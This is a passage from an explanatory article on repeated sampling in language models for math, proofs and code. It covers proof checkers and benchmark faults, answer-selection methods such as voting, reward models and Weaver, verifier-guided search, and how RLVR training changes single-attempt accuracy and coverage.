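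Training made a larger difference than extra attempts. With 8,192 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved about as many theorems as the 671-billion-parameter version did with 32. Pythagoras-Prover-4B needed only 32 attempts to beat both. STP, an older 7-billion-parameter model, proved only 67.6% of the theorems with 25,600 attempts.

MiniF2F is now so easy for the strongest systems that it can't distinguish between them. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, leaves more room for improvement. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48 problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 with 32 attempts and 47 with 1,024. Seed-Prover solved 331, but it is unclear how much computation it used.

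These models generate much longer attempts than those in the 2024 experiment. On PutnamBench, Pythagoras-Prover generates about 18,700 tokens per attempt, most of them reasoning before the proof, so 32 attempts come to about 600,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each theorem, each with at most 200 tokens, for a total of at most 2 million.

To test whether the models depended on having seen the benchmark, Leang and colleagues had another model alter the MiniF2F theorems. With 32 attempts, every model they tested did worse on the altered versions. Coverage fell from 86.1% to 83.2% for Pythagoras-Prover-4B and from 89.8% to 85.0% for the 32B version. These small drops suggest that the models do not simply reproduce memorised proofs. Leang and colleagues checked that the altered theorems were well formed but not that all were provable, so the drops are hard to interpret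 more precisely.

### Using the checker during an attempt

A proof checker's error messages can help a model correct a failed proof. With 32 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems without corrections and 57 with them. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) reports that correction also beat independent attempts for every model tested, with a budget of 32 tries on samples of 50 problems. The best models in that study cost up to $0.075 per attempt, so 10,000 attempts at one theorem would cost up to $750.

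Corrections also take computation, because the model has to process its earlier attempts and the error messages. Leang and colleagues estimated the computation used in the step where the model relates each token to earlier ones. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems with independent attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with corrections and used slightly more of this computation. The two models were trained differently, so this does not show which method is better in general.

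Kripner and Straka check every tactic with Lean. Their model, NanoProof, proposes several tactics for a goal and continues from those that Lean accepts. It has 1 billion parameters, about six times as many as Pythia-160M, and they trained it from scratch on mathematical text and Lean proofs. It proved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test theorems with 16 searches of 512 steps each. A small model can therefore prove many competition theorems, but this one had specialised training and constant feedback from Lean.

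### Errors that a proof checker can miss

A proof checker guarantees only that a proof proves the formal statement it is given. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the formal statement may not match the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translation that overlooks such rules can turn a true theorem into a false one or make a hard theorem trivial.

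Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 faults that a computer could prove. They corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two models on the originals and the corrections. Neither model proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected statements and the other proved two. Coverage cannot reach 100% on a benchmark that contains unprovable statements, however many attempts a model makes. Other faults make theorems easier to prove and raise the scores.

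The software around the kernel can also accept invalid proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Kripner and Straka found 12 false proofs by NanoProof that an older program for communicating with Lean had accepted, although Lean itself rejected them. Such bugs matter more when a model makes many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 triggers a bug, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false proof.

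Stricter checks catch most of these errors. Leang and colleagues accept a proof only if it contains no placeholders for missing steps and includes the original theorem word for word. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical conjectures, uses a program called Comparator, which requires the theorem's statement to match the original exactly, allows only approved axioms, and has the kernel recheck the whole proof in an isolated environment.

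Even the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, but another, which they fixed six days later, could make even Comparator accept a proof of a false statement. Exploiting either bug required deliberately malicious code, so they are unlikely to affect ordinary sampled proofs. A separate checker called nanoda did not have the second bug, but it had a different one, and a single malicious proof could exploit both nanoda's bug and Lean's second one.

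## Choosing one answer without a perfect verifier

A user with an ordinary MATH question has no automatic verifier or answer key. After 10,000 attempts, the user has a long list of conflicting answers and must submit one. Choosing that answer is called selection, and the accuracy of that choice matters more to the user than coverage does.

### Voting and reward models

Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the attempts, even if fewer than half of them reached it.

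Two other common methods use a reward model, a model trained to score how good a response is. In best-of-N, the reward model scores all N attempts, and the user takes the answer from the one with the highest score. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of all attempts that end in the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

total(a) = Σ r_i, summed over the attempts i that end in answer a

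Here r_i is the score of attempt i. If all scores are equal, this is the same as majority voting.

All three methods can miss a rare correct answer. In the MATH problem about Tom's marbles, there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellow marbles, so the answer is 7. Forgetting the yellow pair gives 6, and treating the three yellow marbles as distinct gives 15. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and only three give the answer 7. The table shows invented scores between 0 and 1.

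| Answer | Attempts | Average score | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| 7 (correct) | 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Various others | 22 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 4.4 |

The answer 6 wins under every method, even though the reward model gives the correct attempts the highest average score. Best-of-N fails because one of the 45 attempts ending in 6 happens to score 0.94. In the weighted vote, the correct answer would lose even if all three of its attempts scored 1, because the attempts ending in 6 average more than 3/45, or about 0.07.

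More attempts would not change the result of either vote. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the answer 7 would get 300 votes and the answer 6 would get 4,500. Best-of-N might do better or worse, because there would be more correct attempts but also more wrong ones that could score very high.

### The plateau on MATH

Brown and colleagues tried all three methods on the two Llama 3 Instruct models' attempts at MATH problems. Their reward model was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked highly for reasoning on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. To see how the number of attempts affected the results, they averaged over 100 random subsets of each size.

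For the 8B model, the biggest improvement by any method between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem out of 128. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% over the same range, or by 20 problems. With 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most chose the right answer to 53 problems, although the attempts included correct answers to 126.

Selection helps at first. Bay and Yearick calculate from the same attempts that the 8B model gets about 27% of single attempts right, so choosing well among 100 attempts adds about 13 percentage points. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts adds less than one more point.

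### The modal ceiling

Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of majority voting must level off. On any one problem, a model gives each possible answer with a certain probability. As the attempts accumulate, the share that end in a given answer approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. The vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer, or mode. Across a benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems whose mode is correct, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

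If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts eventually make voting worse. Suppose that 40% of the model's attempts give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct answer, and the rest are all different. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, and coverage approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. But a vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time.

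Bay and Yearick tested voting on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set, using 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. For about 215 of the 500 problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but the vote selected a wrong one.

The model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems that voting got right were therefore ones the model usually got wrong. The correct answer won the vote on those problems because the wrong answers were spread over many values.

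The proof does not apply to best-of-N, whose accuracy depends on the reward model. A perfect reward model would make that accuracy equal to coverage, while one that favoured common answers would be limited to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Brown and colleagues tested only one reward model, so the plateau they found does not show how well a better one would do.

### Combining many weak verifiers

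*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are reward models, and others are general language models prompted to judge whether a solution is correct.

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, drops the worst verifiers, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. A plain average of the scores would give a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. For example, if a verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 4. If it accepts 60% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

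Measuring these acceptance rates directly would take many solutions already marked as right or wrong. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree with one another. Let π be the share of solutions that are correct, and let verifier i accept a correct solution with probability a_i and a wrong one with probability b_i. If the verifiers make their errors independently, then for any two of them

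P(both accept) = π·a_i·a_j + (1 − π)·b_i·b_j

Weaver can count the left side of each equation without an answer key. Thirty-three verifiers form 528 pairs, which give far more equations than the 66 unknown rates, and Weaver looks for the rates that best fit the equations. It needs marked solutions only to estimate π, for which Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of the questions, or five on MATH-500.

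The table gives their results on MATH-500 with 100 attempts per problem by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 78.0% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% |
| Top-ranked reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% |
| Coverage | 98.6% |

Weaver closes two-thirds of the gap between voting and coverage. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, it scored 80.0%, while voting scored 69.0%.

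The assumption of independent errors is only roughly true. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less than the one before, and attribute this partly to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. They also tried grouping the questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect attempts and fitting separate weights for each group, which a user could not do without knowing which attempts were correct.

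Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a much harder set of competition problems, because few of the attempts were correct. Repeated sampling depends most on a good verifier when correct attempts are rare.

### Checking each solution many times

A model can also check its own solutions. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and then check each solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and accepts or rejects it. The method normally picks the solution with the highest acceptance rate. If the top three are within five percentage points and give different answers, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the method picks the solution that wins the most pairings.

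The table gives the number of correct answers on MATH-500 and on the 15 questions of one AIME exam.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, Exam II |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 426 | 1 |
| Majority vote, 200 attempts | 460 | 4 |
| Majority vote, 1,000 attempts | 460 | 3 |
| Self-verification, 200 attempts | 467 | 8 |
| Coverage, 200 attempts | 495 | 11 |

On MATH-500, voting gets 35 fewer problems right than coverage would allow, and self-verification recovers only seven of them. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-verification would have got 457 right, fewer than voting. The gain on the AIME exam is proportionally much larger, but it comes from a single run on 15 questions.

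One AIME question shows that a verifier can find a very rare correct answer. The question asks for the number of triples of non-negative integers that satisfy two equations, and the answer is 601. Only one of the 200 solutions reached 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The checks accepted the correct solution 98% of the time and the solutions that gave 1 only 36% of the time. The next-highest acceptance rate was 76%, for the 11 solutions that gave 6.

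Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one correct attempt, accuracy rose with the number of attempts, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing to the verifier. Their explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to include a correct solution that is rigorous and clearly written, which makes it easier to recognize.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that, with all this checking, the full procedure generates about 130 million tokens and costs $650 for one AIME question. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks lowers the cost to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker lowers it to $12.

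How well self-verification works also depends heavily on the model and the instructions. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, self-verification with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 78.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of right and wrong solutions that had been difficult for Gemini and gave them to other models with only a simple prompt. GPT-4o rejected 31% of the wrong solutions, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, rejected 69%. A model that accepted 80% of solutions at random would have rejected 20% of the wrong ones.

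### Tests written by the model

A model can write its own software tests when the user has none. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues that human reviewers had judged solvable. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate edits to the code, each with a script meant to reproduce the problem and show whether the edit had fixed it.

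CodeMonkeys runs these scripts on all the candidate edits and keeps the three that pass the most. The model then writes new tests to distinguish between the three, looks at the results, and either writes another test or chooses one of the edits.

| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the ten edits | 45.8% |
| Vote by the model's tests | 53.0% |
| Choice by the model without tests | 52.0% |
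| Top three by tests, then choice by the model | 55.6% |
| Top three by tests, then new tests and choice | 57.4% |
| Coverage | 69.8% |

The full method recovers about half of the difference between a random choice and coverage. It accounts for only $132 of the benchmark's total cost of about $2,300, most of which went to generating the edits and tests.

Ehrlich and colleagues also used the same selection method on a pool that combined their edits with those of the four best systems on the public leaderboard. Coverage rose to 80.8% and the final score to 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the four systems alone. But the gap between coverage and the final score grew from 12.4 to 14.6 points.

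These tests can be wrong in the same way as the code, since one model writes both. CodeMonkeys also chooses among only ten edits, of which nearly half are correct on average, so its results are little evidence of how well a system could find one correct attempt among thousands.

### Using a verifier during the search

A verifier can also guide the attempts while the model is still writing them. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang compared this approach with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. In their method, beam search, the generator proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the best continue (one in eight in the main comparison).

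The experiments tested two kinds of verifier. A process reward model judges whether each step is correct, while an outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The table gives DeepSeekMath's coverage on MATH using search with an outcome value model, minus its coverage using plain sampling, so a positive number means that search did better.

| Difficulty level | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
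|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| 2 | +23.0 points | −6.0 points |
| 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| 4 | +17.7 points | −19.3 points |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |

Step-by-step search does better than plain sampling for a single solution but falls behind as the number of solutions grows, especially on the hardest problems. Over MATH as a whole, plain sampling overtook search at four solutions. Search used no less computation, since it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

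This happens because the verifier sometimes discards every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Yu and colleagues traced 80% of DeepSeekMath's failed searches on MATH to this mistake. The rest failed because the generator had not proposed a usable step. The risk of discarding every good path grows with the length of the solution. If the verifier has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good path at each of ten steps, the search has only a 60% chance of finishing with one. Independent attempts don't carry this risk because no verifier can stop them early.

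Adding some randomness to the choice of partial solutions reduced the problem. With the most random setting, the search kept a usable path on MATH about six percentage points more often. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would help.

The comparison measures coverage, so it does not include choosing a final answer. Plain sampling produces a correct solution for more problems, but the user still has to recognize which sample is correct.

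### More samples but no more correct choices

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, examined which correct answers a verifier misses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve geometry problems and sampled 16 solutions to each of 441 hard ones. They then scored these solutions with a second 7-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on more than 31,000 solutions marked as right or wrong.

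Going from eight samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but raised the accuracy of the verifier-weighted vote only from 37.87% to 37.99%. With 16 samples, majority voting scored 33.56% and best-of-N scored 36.51%, so the trained verifier helped, but most of the gap between majority voting and coverage remained.

The table sorts the problems by how many of the 16 solutions were correct.

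| Correct solutions among 16 | Best-of-N | Verifier-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one of the 16 solutions is correct, a random choice would be right 6.25% of the time. Best-of-N does better, but the weighted vote does worse, because wrong answers that appear several times outweigh a single correct one. When three or more solutions are correct, the weighted vote's preference for common answers becomes an advantage.

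Further samples add so little because many of the newly covered problems have only one or two correct solutions, and both methods usually get these wrong. The difficulty of the problems, rather than the number of correct solutions, could also explain this pattern. Yue and Qu therefore looked at 75 problems for which this number varied between repetitions of the experiment. The weighted vote was right about 25 percentage points more often when at least three solutions were correct than when only one or two were. This comparison does not prove that the number of correct solutions is the cause, since their quality may have varied too.

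A verifier can do well on a common measure of quality and still be bad at choosing answers. Given a random correct solution and a random wrong one, possibly from different problems, the verifier scored the correct one higher about 82% of the time. But to be chosen, a correct solution must score higher than every wrong one for the same problem. When a problem had only one correct solution, that solution did so less than 15% of the time.

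A larger generator with 14 billion parameters did not solve the problem of choosing one answer. It raised coverage by 2.8 percentage points and the accuracy of the weighted vote by 0.6 points, and the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Models under one billion parameters

For very small models, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a larger model chooses the answer. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with the best selection or search method for each case. The reward models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, at least three times as many as the generator.

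Liu and colleagues found that small generators did better with verifier-guided search and large ones with best-of-N. This does not contradict Yu and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen answer rather than coverage. They also found that reward models often worked poorly on solutions from generators other than the one that produced their training data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, search with some reward models was less accurate than majority voting.

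A small model can serve as the verifier if it is trained to imitate a stronger system. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. But the scores it was trained on came from verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters, and the solutions it judged came from a 70-billion-parameter generator. Its test questions also came from the same benchmark as its training questions.

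Two other studies did not test models this small. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) leaves out models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters on the grounds that they cannot solve complex problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge their own answers. Their smallest model also had 1.5 billion parameters, and its accuracy in judging solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. When they trained the same model to solve problems instead, its accuracy as a judge was almost unchanged, at 46.0%.

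No model with fewer than one billion parameters judged its own solutions in these experiments. Brown and colleagues tested selection only on the two Llama 3 Instruct models, so they reported 57% coverage for Pythia-160M but did not measure how often an answer chosen from its samples would be correct.

Majority voting would probably do very badly for Pythia-160M, whose success rates on the 128 problems add up to only about 0.35. If the most common answer to every problem made up at least 5% of the attempts, each correct vote would require a success rate of at least 5%, so voting could be right on at most six problems. Counting the votes in the released attempts would test this.

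Verifying answers from small models would be much harder than in the experiments with larger models. On the hardest level of MATH, Zhao and colleagues' checks wrongly rejected 14% of Gemini's correct solutions and wrongly accepted 17% of the incorrect ones. On the problems Pythia-160M solved at least once, it averaged 48 correct answers per 10,000 attempts. At the same error rates, the checks would accept about 41 of those correct answers and about 1,700 wrong ones.

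The real error rates could be lower, since many of Pythia-160M's wrong attempts may be obvious nonsense. But a verifier that examines the reasoning should also reject correct answers that the model reached by faulty steps or guessing, and a better verifier will reject more of them.

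## What training adds to coverage

A training program that has the answer key can pick out a model's rare correct attempts and reward them, which tests whether high coverage reflects hidden ability. If those attempts come from a method that also works on other problems, rewarding them should make that method more common and raise the single-attempt score on problems the model has not seen. If they come from guesses, rewarding them should help little on new problems. For example, rewarding the answer 7 to the problem about Tom's marbles teaches the model to answer 7, which is wrong for most other problems.

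The test needs new problems, because a model can memorise the answers to the ones it trains on. It also needs an improvement too large for guessing to explain, since training could raise Pythia-160M's score about tenfold just by teaching it to answer 2 every time.

### How RLVR works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, without worked solutions. In each round, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, at each problem in a batch. A grading program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The next round uses the adjusted model.

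A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i has the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and that of each wrong attempt is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem gives no signal.

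In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that when a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. At Pythia-160M's average success rate of 0.27%, the share would be at least 97.9%. At least at first, almost all the computation would go into groups from which the model learns nothing.

Some versions of RLVR learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If a wrong attempt gets a reward of −1 and the program does not subtract the group's mean, training makes all eight attempts less likely. This shifts probability to other attempts but does not indicate which of them would be correct.

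The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO can still favour sound reasoning. They assume that a sound chain of thought leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with a lower probability β. If a share s of the attempts are sound and the groups are large, the average advantages are

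sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

The proof is less reassuring when the model is very weak and the groups are small. If s is 0.2%, α is 90% and β is 2%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would include a sound attempt, and only about 8% of rewarded attempts would be sound.

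### Higher scores and lower coverage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions on six math benchmarks, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. An open project had trained their RLVR versions with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training set.

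The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, with 128 attempts each, the 32B base model covered about nine percentage points more than its RLVR version.

The RLVR models mostly solved problems that the base models also solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Results on programming problems were similar. In a stretch of about 50 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

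Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table shows how training with GRPO changed the model's results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
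| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose by 16 points, but on the new Omni-MATH problems it rose by only three, and coverage fell by more than four points.

On MATH-500, RLVR training more than doubled the single-attempt score but barely changed coverage, as one would expect if the base model already had usable ability but applied it unreliably. At 256 attempts, the RLVR model was still ahead of the base model by one point, or five problems, after 150 training steps, and models trained with the other five RLVR algorithms in the comparison were also slightly ahead. The base model did not overtake the RLVR model until training reached 300 steps.

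Some of the jump on MATH-500 probably reflects better formatting rather than better mathematics. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and report that without them the models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used a more lenient grader that accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was correct. With this grader, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64.5% on MATH-500 to 77.5% after GRPO. That 13-point gain is much smaller than the 40 points above, though this base model already had extra training in mathematics.

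RLVR also turned only part of the base model's coverage into reliable success. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the best of the six algorithms got 28.1% of attempts right, while the base model solved 69.1% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

RLVR models write less varied solutions, which could explain their lower coverage. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an RLVR model until its output was as random as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lack of variety is only part of the explanation.

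Yue and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than their paper's title might suggest. On their project page, they write that they do not claim RL can never take a model beyond its base, and that larger models or more training data could change the result.

### Checks on the base models' reasoning

Guessing could inflate the base models' coverage on AIME, because 1,024 random guesses per problem would cover about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the 7B RLVR model solved.

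Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain of thought. The RLVR model also solved 25, and 23 of them had at least one.

For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the 7B base model for answers without any reasoning and dropped any problem it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these 18 in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One of the seven was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one valid chain of reasoning. The RLVR model solved six hard problems, four of them with a valid chain.

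These results are much better than those for Pythia-12B, whose correct answers on MATH mostly came from faulty solutions. But the audits were more lenient, because they counted a problem if even one chain was valid, no matter how many lucky guesses the model also made. The AIME sample was also very small.

Yue and colleagues did not audit MATH-500 in this way. They argue on their project page that its answers are hard to guess because they include roots, fractions and symbolic expressions. This is only partly convincing, because about half of the MATH training problems have one of the 100 most common answers. The programming results are better evidence, since unit tests are hard to pass by guessing.

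The project page also discusses four AIME problems that another team's RL model had solved within 64 attempts and its starting model had not. With more attempts, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120. Random guessing would find a given AIME answer within 5,120 attempts more than 99% of the time, so these successes mean little without correct reasoning, but the page shows a correct chain of thought for each problem.

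### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated the same way but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is an RLVR version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on about 17,000 math problems with integer answers. The base model quickly caught up with it when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

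On one AIME problem, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, by faulty reasoning. The problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model's solution assumes that the rhombus is a square, then puts the crossing point somewhere other than the origin and treats it as a point on the hyperbola.

RLVR helped less on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, the base model could solve the problems by sound reasoning with enough attempts, so the two models differed little. The RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on math problems with integer answers.

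The reply therefore changes the conclusion for AIME more than for MATH. On MATH-500, both groups find that the base model can match the RLVR model given enough attempts, and Wen and colleagues find this even when the reasoning must be correct.

Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning because reading so many solutions by hand would have taken too long. The judge checked each chain of reasoning three times. They calculated the results under three rules, which required one, two or all three checks to accept the chain. They also read cases where the base model had a few correct answers but the judge rejected all the reasoning.

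Three checks by one model are not fully independent. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of flawed chains would accept a flawed chain on all three checks less than 1% of the time if its errors were independent, but 20% of the time if it repeated the same errors on every check. The judge could also favour one model's writing style, which would bias the comparison.

Wen and colleagues also found higher coverage after RLVR on programming problems. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even with up to 1,024 attempts. A second RLVR model trained from the same starting model also did better, but only on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues got different results on programming problems with other models and other training methods, so the effect of RLVR on coverage seems to depend on how the training is done.

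Rewarding final answers doesn't remove all flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the training problems correctly almost every time. But on a typical one of these problems, the judge still found errors in about 30% of the solutions with correct answers. The model could learn nothing more from these problems, because every attempt earned the same reward.

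### Why RLVR can shrink coverage

Two studies from 2026 trace the loss of coverage to the small number of attempts in each group. Zhou argues that problems the model rarely solves are most at risk. Most groups of attempts at these problems contain no correct solution, so they provide no training signal. But training on easier problems changes the parameters that all problems share, which can make the rare correct solutions even rarer before training rewards them.

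Zhou supports this with three GRPO training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, but the data are hard to rely on. The results for the base model and one of the runs are identical to those of Yue and colleagues, so the work is not an independent replication. The counts of lost problems also seem inconsistent, with about 201 lost in total but about 654 among the rarely solved problems alone.

Yuan and colleagues describe the loss as overtraining. If a problem has success rate p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k at the rate

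k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is 12.5%. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, further training on that problem usually does little for coverage at 256 attempts, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average single-attempt score on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

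During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. A few of the gains may be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving each wrong attempt a negative reward. This raised coverage above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Coverage tended to fall when they trained the model only on problems it already solved more often.

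They then designed a method that gives most weight to the unsolved problems. The table compares it with GRPO.

| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| New method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method keeps most of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy without losing coverage. It is less clear that the method expands coverage. It covers two more problems than the base model on MATH-500 and three more on AIME 2025, with almost no gain on Minerva or OlympiadBench.

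### Whether longer training extends coverage

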